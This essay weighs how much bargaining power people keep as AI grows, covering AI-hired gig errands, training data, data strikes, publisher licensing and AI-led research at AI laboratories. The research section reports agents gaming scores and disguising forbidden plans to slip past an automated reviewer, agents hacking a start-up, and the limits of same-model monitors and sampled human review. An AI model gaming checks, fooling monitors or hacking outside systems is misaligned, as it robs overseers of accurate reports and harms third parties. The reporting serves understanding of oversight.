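Location can also protect people from competition, since someone in Karachi can't collect a parcel in San Francisco, but people could do 92% of the February listings remotely. YeckehZaare found that 48.5% of the May tasks required physical action, though a person can do some of these, such as filming household chores, almost anywhere. Even when location matters, a task in a big city may attract plenty of applicants, as the parcel pickup did.

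A union could set a minimum price. If all 45 people in the example refused to work for less than $30, pay would be at least $30 however many applied. But unlike the West Coast docks, RentAHuman is open to anyone, and its profiles list more than 100 countries. Requesters could also hire through other sites. PYMNTS's *Upwork Embeds Freelance Marketplace Inside Top AI Tools* (2026) reports that Upwork has made its freelancers easier for AI users to reach.

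RentAHuman could set a minimum price itself, or make requesters pay for any work they demand from applicants. It takes a cut of each payment, so higher prices would earn it more per job, but they could also drive away requesters, who are already scarce. The company may also earn money from workers. Liteplo's profile on the *RentAHuman* page of Y Combinator's website claims $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks. Y Combinator is a start-up investor that backs the company. Becher reports that workers can buy a verified account for $9.99 a month and that requesters pay no subscription. If all the recurring revenue came from these accounts, about 2,000 people were paying for a better chance of being hired, and the company could profit from having many applicants even if few of them found work.

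### Would more demand give workers more power?

RentAHuman's founders argue that AI will create demand for more human work. Agents might pay for errands that no person would have bothered to arrange, and an agent that runs a business could need many such errands. PYMNTS's *WorkWhile CEO Bets AI Creates a Worker Shortage, Not a Job Shortage* (2026) reports a similar prediction from Simon Khalaf, who runs a company that matches workers with jobs and expects investment in AI to make workers harder to find. Both companies would benefit if these predictions came true, but the economic reasoning is sound. If demand grew until only two people competed for each errand instead of 45, pay in the example would rise fivefold.

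New work gives people more bargaining power only if it grows faster than the number of people who want it, and in RentAHuman's first weeks the number of people grew faster. By the end of May, 531 of the 981 listings that YeckehZaare collected were marked as cancelled. Two rival sites had only one listing between them. This is thin evidence about agents' demand for workers in a few years, when agents may run more businesses, but it gives no sign yet of a shortage of workers.

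Some of the new demand for people may also be temporary. RentAHuman now collects data for robotics companies, including recordings of household chores. People who sell these recordings are helping to build machines that could later do the chores, and perhaps the errands too.

### Who is the employer?

RentAHuman also mentions an AI-managed laundromat among its experiments. The company says such projects help it learn how agents hire workers, spend money and recover when something goes wrong. In its description, the company doesn't say who could dismiss the staff, approve their pay or shut the experiment down, or report any results. So the laundromat is evidence that the company is trying to put an AI in charge of a business, but not that the AI has an employer's authority.

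The law limits what that authority could be. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that no legal system recognises an AI agent as a person. Any employer a worker has must therefore be a person or a company. Legislators didn't write contract and labour law for such arrangements, so a worker who doesn't get paid may struggle to establish whom to sue.

It is easier to tell who controls an errand in practice. The agent may choose the worker and judge the proof that the work was done, but its operator supplies the money and can disconnect the agent. The site holds the payment, and in March its founders were still dealing with payment errors by hand. A requester can close a task without recording that anyone was hired.

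Tani thinks people would love to have an AI boss because it wouldn't yell at them or play office politics, and some might. But a worker who wants better pay still has to get it from whoever funds the agent, and the site's labels don't reliably show who that is.

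## Human data for training

People who supply data have less to withhold than people who supply labour, because AI developers can copy data, store it and use it again for years. If a novelist stops writing, developers still have every book already in print, whereas a technician who walks out stops repairing servers that day. The size of this difference depends on the kind of data.

### Four kinds of data

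A model learns language and general knowledge from published text, and it learns which answers people want from ratings and expert demonstrations. Fresh facts, such as election results, update it on events since its training ended. Robots learn movements from recordings of people doing physical work.

| Kind of data | Can people withhold it? | Can they recall what they have supplied? | Possible substitutes |
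|---|---|---|---|
| Published text | Only partly | Rarely | AI-written text, or old text used again |
| Ratings and demonstrations | Yes | No, since the buyer normally owns them | Ratings by AI, or answers that a program can check |
| Fresh facts | Until publication | No, but they go out of date | Another reporter, public records or sensors |
| Recordings of physical skill | Yes | Rarely | Simulation, or robots' own practice |

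Text is the hardest of the four to withhold. A publisher can put its pages behind a paywall or tell AI companies' programs not to copy them, but this often fails. According to Digiday's *Reach CEO touts Google AI deal as a template*, the British newspaper group Reach counted well over 100 million successful copies of its material in six months. Refusing one developer may not be enough either, because AI companies also try to train on the output of one another's models (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025, *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*).

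*Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* describes two of the jobs people do to train a model. They write ideal answers to difficult prompts for the model to imitate, and they rank several of the model's own answers. Developers often train a second model to predict those rankings, and it can score millions of new answers without further human input. The raters can stop work at any time, but the developer can still use the second model after new human rankings stop.

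Stockpiled data helps least with new facts, because an archive from 2025 can't contain the result of an election in November 2026. The supplier who learns a fact first has the most to withhold, but a news agency can keep a result to itself only until it publishes. US copyright protects the wording of a report but not the facts in it, so other outlets can then repeat those facts in their own words.

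To record a physical skill, someone has to wear a camera or steer a robot, so people can decline to do it. Anyone who declines to record laundry folding is easy to replace because so many people can do it, though a surgeon would be harder to replace. Robots can also produce training data themselves by practising in simulations or recording their own attempts at work, but simulations are less useful for skills that depend on touch.

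### What replaces human ratings and examples

To replace human raters with AI feedback, a developer writes instructions describing a good answer. One model produces two answers to the same question, another picks the one that fits the instructions better, and training makes the first model more likely to give answers like the chosen one. Lee and colleagues tested this at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). Human judges compared summaries from models trained on AI or human feedback with summaries from a model trained on neither. They preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries 71% of the time and the human-feedback model's 73% of the time. When they compared the two feedback-trained models directly, they had no preference.

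People had still written the instructions and judged the results. Such work can be saved and reused, as in HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical advice. For that test, 262 doctors wrote 48,562 grading criteria for 5,000 conversations, and a model now applies them to each new answer. OpenAI would need doctors again when medical advice changed or when it wanted to test something the criteria didn't cover.

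Software can check some answers without a human judge. A developer can give a model a maths problem with a known answer, or a programming task with tests, and let it try many times. A program marks each attempt, and training makes the successful ones more likely. A proof checker can verify every step of a mathematical proof. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in January 2025 that this kind of training had raised one model's score on a difficult American maths competition from 15.6% to 71.0%, without any human-written solutions to imitate.

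However, the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. DeepSeek first trained the version it released as R1 on thousands of readable examples, some of which people had cleaned up. Checkable rewards also work only when a program can recognise success, and no program can reliably tell whether a eulogy will comfort a family.

*Absolute Zero* (2025) goes further and has the model invent its own problems. The process runs as follows:

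1. The model writes a short computer program and an input for it.
2. A computer runs the program. It rejects programs that crash, do something unsafe or give different outputs on different runs, and it records the output of the rest.
3. The model gets the problem back with one part missing. It has to predict the output, find an input that would produce the output, or write a program that fits several examples.
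4. The computer checks the answer by running code.
5. The model earns a reward for solving problems and another for inventing useful ones. A problem that it always or never solves earns nothing.

In *Absolute Zero*, a small model's average score on coding and maths tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4 after training that used no human-written problems. But the model had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code. The "zero" refers only to the later stage of training, so the result provides little evidence about whether a developer could have done without the earlier human data.

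Models can also write the text that other models learn from. Typically, a model rewrites an existing web page as a clearer article or a set of questions and answers, and the developer removes poor results. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models to compare mixtures of this rewritten text and ordinary web text. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached a given accuracy in predicting text after 5 to 10 times less training than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text alone.

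Human text still improved the results, and the rewritten pages were originally human text too. Substitutes for human ratings are close enough to the real thing that a strike by ordinary raters would probably do little damage. Experts have more leverage where no program can check the answer and the developer hasn't yet recorded what they know.

### Model collapse

If models could not learn safely from other models' output, developers would always need people. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known evidence that models cannot do this safely in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a replacement for the articles, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. The models became worse at predicting real text, and their error score rose from about 20 to 28. Given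 a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Models trained on the output of earlier models get worse because a sample leaves things out. If a rare word doesn't appear in the text that one model generates, the next model can't learn it. Each model also copies the previous model's mistakes and adds its own. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

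*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) replies that developers don't throw away their old data. If they keep the real data and add each generation's output to it, the damage stays limited. To see why, suppose the "model" is only an estimate of people's average height from 1,000 measurements. It generates 1,000 artificial measurements around its estimate, and the next model learns from those.

If each batch replaces the last, every generation adds a new random error of the same typical size. The variance, a measure of how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth, is then G times as large after G generations as it was after the first. If each batch joins the old ones, the batch from generation G makes up only 1/G of the data. Its new error shrinks by the same factor, and since variance depends on the square of the error, it adds only 1/G². The total is

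1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/G²,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

| Generation | Variance if new data replaces old | Variance if new data joins old | Real share of the combined data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 10% |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 1% |

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) finds the same limit in a wider family of statistical models. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) stresses that the share of real data can fall towards zero without errors growing out of control. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable in its model when synthetic data replaces all real data, but finds that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome.

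*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this, since it finds that collapse generally persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data. But it asks a different question. It holds the total amount of data fixed and compares a mixture with the same amount of real data, and the mixture does worse. Both results can be true. Synthetic text can be a poorer material than human text without sending models into a spiral. (*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, so the disagreement partly concerns how much damage deserves that name.)

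Neither side of this debate shows that people have leverage. If models collapse without human text, developers need it, but they already hold enormous amounts that its writers can't take back. Both sides accept keeping old data as a remedy, and developers can do that with the text they have already stockpiled. The finding about collapse mainly helps owners of large archives from before chatbots, which are more often websites or publishers than the people who wrote the text.

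Even if the reply is right, developers can still lack up-to-date facts. The calculation above assumes that average height never changes. Keeping the old measurements stops the estimate from drifting, but it can't show that people have grown taller. Developers need new observations for that, so people could have leverage over them even without model collapse.

### Data strikes

Nicholas Vincent and several co-authors have studied what people could achieve by withholding data together. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) defines data leverage as the power people gain when technology depends on data they generate. People can use this power by withholding or deleting data, supplying harmful data, or giving data to a competitor.

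Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019), in *Data Strikes*, simulated the first of these on a program that recommends films, using one million ratings from 6,040 users of the website MovieLens. In each simulation, a random group of users deleted their ratings and the researchers retrained the program on the rest. The strikers kept using the site, but the program could only rank films for them by average rating. The researchers measured how many of the films that people had liked appeared near the top of their lists.

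With everyone's ratings, the program found 77.4% of these films. When 30% of users went on strike, it found 76.7%. Ranking films by average rating alone would have found about 76%, so the strike removed about half the benefit of personal recommendations. When 37.5% of users went on strike, the program did no better than a method from 1999.

A larger dataset made the company less vulnerable. The researchers repeated the test with 20 million ratings:

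| Effect of a strike by 30% of users | 1 million ratings | 20 million ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Number of strikers | about 1,800 | about 41,400 |
| Loss of the benefit of personalisation, all users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Loss among users who did not strike | 25.4% | 4.2% |

In the larger dataset, the people who stayed had mostly expressed the same preferences as those who left. A strike there would have needed 77% of users to hurt non-strikers as much as in the smaller dataset. Most of the damage fell on the strikers, who lost their own recommendations. Quartz calculated that a 30% strike at Netflix would have needed about 55 million subscribers.

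A strike did more damage to people whose tastes resembled the strikers'. When half the women in the smaller dataset withdrew their ratings, the other women's results fell about four times as much as everyone else's. This suggests that a small group with unusual knowledge could matter more to an AI developer than a much larger group whose writing resembles everyone else's. Leaving the site altogether was far more effective than withholding ratings, because the company got nothing from users who had gone. When 30% of users boycotted the site, the share of liked films that the program delivered fell from 77.4% to 53.9%.

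Both versions of the film experiment assume that strikers can delete their past data and that the company then retrains its program. If strikers can't delete that data, the company can keep using it, which weakens the strike. Suppose a developer has 20 years of text and people write the same amount every year. If 30% of writers withhold everything for a year, the developer ends the year with 1.4% less text than it would have had. If they could also delete their past work, it would have 30% less.

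Deleting the files may not be enough either, because a trained model keeps what it learned from them. Vincent and colleagues call this "data laundering" and argue that strikers would need a legal guarantee against it. The US Federal Trade Commission set a precedent in 2021 when it made a company delete both its customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them. A court might be slower to order this for a large language model, because retraining one would be much more expensive.

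Even a small group can have an effect by supplying harmful data. Vincent and colleagues cite experiments in which changing less than 1% or about 3% of the training data noticeably affected a program that sorts items into categories. But supplying harmful data can be illegal, and a company that spots the data can delete it, leaving the same effect as an ordinary strike. The harmful data also can't spoil copies that the company made earlier.

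Users may gain more leverage by giving their data to a company's competitor. Vincent and Hecht (2021), in *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage" Against Technology Companies?*, simulated users giving their data to a small rival of a large company. The tasks were sorting images, detecting abusive comments, and two kinds of recommendation. When 20% of users took part, the rival closed at least 80% of the gap between a very poor system's performance and the large company's on every task. In some cases, 5% of users were enough to close half the gap.

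The same numbers are discouraging for strikers. If a rival can do that well with data from 20% of users, the original company can do as well for its remaining users after 80% have deleted their data. By Emerson's logic, a rival could still give users leverage by offering them an alternative. But building a competitor to a leading language model also takes a lot of money and computing power, which users can't supply by transferring their data.

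### The Anthropic settlement

In 2025, authors obtained a $1.5 billion settlement from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It is the largest known copyright payment in US history. According to Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026), the settlement received final approval in July 2026 and covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each. Authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of the books.

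Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors was for piracy. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on the books was fair use, meaning US copyright law allowed it without permission. But Anthropic had also saved more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library". The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* reports that damages at trial could have run into the hundreds of billions of dollars. That risk gave the authors leverage that didn't depend on their writing more books.

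Anthropic had also bought millions of printed books, removed the bindings and scanned the pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026). Alsup ruled that this was fair use too. If other courts agree, the most a developer would have to pay to train on a published book is roughly the cost of buying and scanning one copy, which is far below $3,000, and the author would receive nothing if that copy were second-hand.

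Other courts may not agree. TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) notes that the settlement sets no binding precedent and that many similar lawsuits continue. About 350 authors opted out, some hoping to win more on their own. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, but it can keep using Claude, and the authors gained no say in what Claude does.

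### What news publishers sell

News publishers increasingly sell AI companies live access, which lets an AI system look up an article when someone asks a question. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports that training is becoming less common in the deals that the analyst Rob Kelly tracks. Digiday's *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* also reports that live access is worth more than training on material that companies have already collected. One would expect this if companies can keep reusing old text but need a continuing supply of new facts.

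According to the same Digiday report, Meta agreed to pay News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal, up to $50 million a year for three years. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*, links Anthropic's first payment to a news publisher, the Associated Press, to the US election in November 2026. Anthropic had previously relied on fair use for training, but a fair-use ruling about old books couldn't provide it with election results.

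Publishers also have less freedom to refuse than these deals suggest. Many depend on Google for readers, and TheWrap's *CNN Strikes Multiyear AI Content Deal With Google* reports that Google searches led to 34% fewer page views on publishers' sites than a year earlier. A publisher that withdrew from Google altogether would lose the readers it still sends. CNN hasn't disclosed how much Google pays it or whether Google may train models on CNN's journalism.

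Most known concessions are about money, but a few give publishers slightly more. Reach says that under its deal with Google, it will learn how Google's AI products use its articles. The deal reportedly lasts two years, so Reach can bargain again if Google still needs its news. Publishers' complaints also led Meta to pause a change to its commercial terms in autumn 2026, though only while it explained the change. None of these concessions gives a publisher control over how an AI company designs its models.

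Publishers are trying to bargain together. Tobitt (2026), in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*, describes a group that wants common standards for licensing deals. A separate body, the Internet Licensing Collective, lets publishers of any size license their work together. Digiday's *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* explains that Yahoo pays one fee, which rises with its revenue, and that publishers share the fee according to how Yahoo's AI search engine uses their work.

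A share of revenue can grow with the AI business, unlike the one-off payment that authors got from Anthropic. Mather Economics, an analytics firm that works for publishers, estimates that collective licensing could bring them 15 to 35% of AI companies' revenue. The firm's clients would benefit from such licensing, and so far the licensing collective has announced one licensee.

Vincent, Prewitt and Li want groups like these to negotiate payment, limits on what AI companies may do with the data, and reports on how they use it. They argue that without collective bargaining, competition drives the price of information towards zero because copying it costs almost nothing. They also ask governments to clarify that such bargaining doesn't break competition law, which often forbids rivals to set prices together. Even a successful coalition would probably have more power over future journalism than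 over text AI companies already hold.

### Pay for raters and experts

People who train models directly are easier to pay, because a company has to hire them before it gets any work from them. Their pay varies widely. *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* cites surveys from 2022 and 2023 in which data workers earned $1.10 an hour in Kenya. In India, they earned $2.20 at outsourcing companies and $3.90 on websites that offer small tasks. About half or more of the workers in these countries had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, so education alone didn't protect them from low pay.

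At the high-paying end of the market, Mercor, which recruits professionals to train AI, said in October 2025 that its contractors earned more than $85 an hour on average, and that over 30,000 of them together earned more than $1.5 million a day. That is about $50 a day each, or little more than half an hour's work, so many were probably working only occasionally. High hourly pay shows that expertise was scarce, but experts could still lack steady work or a say in how developers used their answers.

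If a tax lawyer's recorded answers help train a model that later competes with tax lawyers, the lawyer gets only the hourly fee. A royalty would last longer, but a lawyer who asked for one could easily lose the job to another.

The Hollywood writers who struck in 2023 won an agreement that bars studios from requiring writers to use AI and from treating its output as a writer's work when deciding credit. These rules bind the studios but don't stop AI developers from training on old scripts. The writers had leverage over the studios because the studios needed new scripts, and most of the people who wrote them belonged to one union.

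## Human judgment in AI research

Hollywood studios needed people to write new scripts, and AI laboratories still need people to decide what research to do and whether to believe the results. But the laboratories are trying to automate this judgment. They have a stronger reason to do so than almost any other employer, because faster research would give them better models sooner.

Judgment here covers four decisions. Researchers and managers choose a goal, pick an approach that seems likely to reach it, check the results, and decide whether to go ahead with training or releasing a model. (People also use judgment when they rate a model's answers, but a laboratory can store those ratings as training data.)

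A laboratory may want a person to make a research decision because of that person's skill or authority. These reasons would lead to different choices if an AI could decide equally well for less money. A laboratory that needed only the skill would replace the person, but one that needed the authority might not, because its owners want a human they trust to answer for the decision.

For most employees, authority is probably no safer than skill as a source of leverage. An experienced researcher can take years to replace, but a chief executive can transfer the power to approve a project in a day, unless the law specifies who must hold it. Authority therefore protects owners and executives much better than it protects their employees.

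### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, explains that Anthropic used a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. "Leads" means AL4, at which Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL3, it does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher.

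AL5 is much more demanding. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI at that level would find a problem, decide how to address it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use. Anthropic found no area of its research where Claude does all this. The company used its own models to rate the work from Slack messages and other internal records, so nobody outside it has confirmed the 26%. A share of the work is also a poor guide to who makes the decisions, since choosing a project may take far less time than carrying it out.

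OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company now has an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That figure doesn't separate small corrections from interventions that saved the task. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome.

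High-level planning made up a tiny part of the text that OpenAI's agents produced. This fits the claim that people set the priorities, but plans are short, so they would take up little text even if agents wrote all of them.

Researchers' own impressions don't settle the matter either. In March 2026, 130 Anthropic employees estimated how much more they produced with the company's newest model than they would have without AI. The median estimate was about four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic staff survey, which the company had used in a risk report, and found it provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

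Globaia, an educational website, reports that METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 and estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast. This is a second-hand account, so the number is provisional. The estimate also covers only tasks that somebody has already specified, and choosing those tasks is a large part of what people still do.

### Choosing goals

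New employees at Anthropic get a defined task, such as fixing a broken export button, while the most senior employees decide what a team should build next quarter. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals like these, although it can often work out how to reach a goal that someone gives it.

Choosing goals takes skill, because some problems are more useful or easier to solve than others. It also takes authority, because a company's goals depend on what its owners want. Becoming better at research wouldn't give an AI more right to decide those goals, so owners can keep the final say for as long as they want it. Researchers employed to spot promising problems don't have that protection if an AI learns to spot them too.

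Even if AI never learns to set the direction of research, a laboratory may need fewer people to do it. Anthropic argues that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that sudden insights are rarely the cause. If AI does most of that work, people might spend most of their time on the small part that sets its direction. If setting direction takes 5% of a researcher's time and AI takes over the rest, one person can direct as much research as twenty people used to do. The laboratory might respond by doing twenty times as much research or by employing fewer researchers. If it employs fewer, those who stay may have more leverage, as the last West Coast dockworkers did, but most of the others lose theirs.

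### Choosing an approach

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could answer a research question without a score to show how well they were doing. They took questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike the kind it usually handles.

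Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and access to graphics processors. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the original papers' starting hypotheses, but the agents dropped theirs after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried several ways to detect unfamiliar data, failed, and concluded that no such method could work. One of the original researchers called that conclusion "a huge leap".

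The original authors graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference. One got 2 out of 6 and the other got 1, both clear rejections. Neither agent had spent half of its $3,000. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the table experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it made many of the same mistakes, although it ran out of money in just over two days.

Two questions are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They released the reviews so that others could check their interpretation, and they plan to repeat the test with newer models.

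Anthropic's results are more favorable to AI, though they concern much smaller choices. Anthropic found 129 moments when a person working with Claude had taken a detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, given the session's outcome, judged whether the model or the person had made the better choice. The best model's choice was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, the result shows that models are improving but not that they choose better than researchers in general.

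A laboratory may not need an AI with good judgment if it can afford to try nearly everything. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce in small language models, such as deceiving users or flattering them. Each agent proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a model, received a score and tried again. For each test, the score measured how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

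improvement = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A method that raised a model's score from 0.6 to 0.8 on a test with a maximum of 1 achieved half of the possible improvement. Chen and colleagues combined the results across tests with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve the model's score on even one test.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have done well by luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

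Thirty runs started from a human idea, and in another 30 the agents chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well, which suggests that, at least on these tasks, nobody had to tell the agents where to begin. This doesn't show that human ideas are useless, because all the agents had read the same published research.

The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers received $150 an hour. At those prices, a company can run many attempts instead of relying on a researcher's sense of what will work. This works only when attempts are cheap and there is a score to identify the good ones by. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents had no such score, and the approach they chose mattered much more.

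### Checking results

Someone has to design the score, and a bad one can mislead an agent that tries hundreds of methods. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the agents' success depended on what people had chosen to measure. When agents worked to improve performance on only one test, the benefits did not carry over to others, so the researchers used three to five tests for each behaviour in the main experiment, plus another that the agents never saw.

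Chen and colleagues also found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a lucky score. Some agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the automated reviewer would approve it. The monitor that detected the cheating ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it may have missed tricks that people or a different model would have noticed.

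AI can already do some of this checking. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, an AI reviewer found many of the faults that the human experts later raised, and it never recommended accepting either paper. But it listed the worst faults among minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Since both papers were bad, nobody can tell whether the reviewer would recognise good research or reject everything.

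An AI reviewer doesn't have to be very reliable to match human reviewers, who often disagree with each other. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which separate NeurIPS committees judged the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

People may still be valuable as checkers because they make different mistakes from AI. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI agents could produce convincing safety research with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A laboratory would then train a more capable model in the false belief that it was safe. A second copy of the same AI offers limited protection, since it may miss the same errors as the first. People can help catch those errors only if they can follow the work.

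### Deciding whether to proceed

Deciding whether to train or release a model mostly requires authority. An AI might predict the risks better than any executive, but someone still has to decide which risks to accept, and the company's leaders can keep that choice for themselves.

OpenAI's leaders used their power to pause or restrict research in the summer of 2026. After its agents hacked the start-up Hugging Face, the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 7 August it also restricted work on its model Astra, which showed early signs of dangerous hacking ability. Over the following week, staff cut the computing power they assigned to Astra-class models for this kind of training by 59.2%. But they assigned 17.2% more to other models, which offset about 85% of that cut.

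Researchers without the authority to stop a project can object or resign. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) reports that public anxiety about AI grew in September 2026 after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His departure affected public debate, but a laboratory can continue after one resignation if it can hire someone else.

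Even senior technical staff may want outside help to slow AI development. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to make safety rules mandatory. A company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals, so its leaders can feel unable to stop even when they have full authority to do so.

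### How judgment loses its leverage

People can keep their formal role in all four decisions while their influence shrinks, for example if approval becomes routine. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it act without approving each step more often than less experienced users do. They also interrupt it more, so they may have moved from approving everything to watching for trouble, which could be a sensible use of their time. But if a reviewer approves every request without reading it, the company would lose nothing by removing the reviewer.

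People may also become unable to check the work. Kirgis and colleagues had to ask both agents to rewrite their papers because the first versions were so hard to understand. The experts had spent months on the same questions, but one still couldn't separate the important points from the noise. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realize they have no idea what they have been doing. People in that position can refuse to approve something but can't explain what is wrong with it, so a manager under pressure will probably overrule them.

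The supply of skilled people may also shrink. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "anticipatory disinvestment" for investing less in people's skills because everyone expects AI to replace them. This can begin before AI is good enough to do so. A student who expects machines to do research by the time she graduates may choose another career, and a laboratory that expects the same may stop hiring beginners.

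Early anecdotes suggest that people at AI laboratories are teaching one another less. Several OpenAI teams used to hold sessions where researchers could get help with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as coding agents took over much of the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. An Anthropic employee regretted that colleagues no longer asked one another for small favours. Neither company has shown that its researchers are becoming less skilled. But if people learn to choose good projects by first working on other people's, automating junior work could leave nobody trained to take over from senior researchers.

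A shortage of new researchers would hurt people as a group more than it would hurt today's experts. An experienced researcher with less competition could charge more for years, but when that researcher retired, the laboratory would have to rely on AI whether or not the AI was ready.

### Why checking could become more valuable

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic because Claude produces so much code. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a principle from computing which says that when one part of a process speeds up, the slower parts limit the speed of the whole.

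Suppose a change to a program takes ten hours of staff time, eight to write and two to check. If AI cuts the writing to one hour, the change takes three hours, and a team with 100 hours a week can finish about 33 changes instead of 10. Checking would then take up two-thirds of the team's time instead of a fifth, and if staff refused to check changes for a week, they would hold up more than three times as many as before. Even if writing took no time, the team could complete only 50 changes a week unless checking also became faster.

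Checking research takes longer than checking code. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two questions, partly because each expert needed days to review a paper. Chen and colleagues' agents produced far more methods than a person could retest, so the agents had to write a short paper explaining each method before training began. If agents keep producing more, people who can quickly tell good research from bad should become more valuable.

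But a laboratory can respond by automating the checks. Anthropic estimates that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. It would have missed the rest, and an estimate based on past bugs doesn't show how many false alarms engineers would face.

A laboratory can also have people check only a small sample. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at a time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor examined every action, and a separate system flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review. About 50 of these a week, or one in 2,000, reached a person. If each took half an hour to read, one employee could read all 50 in 25 hours, while reading all 100,000 would take about 1,250 full-time staff. A company therefore decides how much human checking to pay for, and that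 amount need not grow with the number of agents.

### Telling the two apart

Anthropic's index can't show which of these is happening. Claude could lead half of the research next year while people check its work more carefully than ever, or while they approve it unread. A laboratory would need to measure what people's judgment changes:

| What to measure | If judgment is losing influence | If checking is becoming scarce and valuable |
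|---|---|---|
| Share of deliberately planted errors that people catch | Falls | Stays high |
| What happens after someone refuses approval | The work goes ahead anyway | The work waits until someone fixes it |
| Finished work waiting for a human check | Little, because most work skips the check | A growing amount |
| Number of new people learning to check | Falls | Rises |
| Time needed to replace an experienced checker | Falls, because AI can do the job | Stays long |

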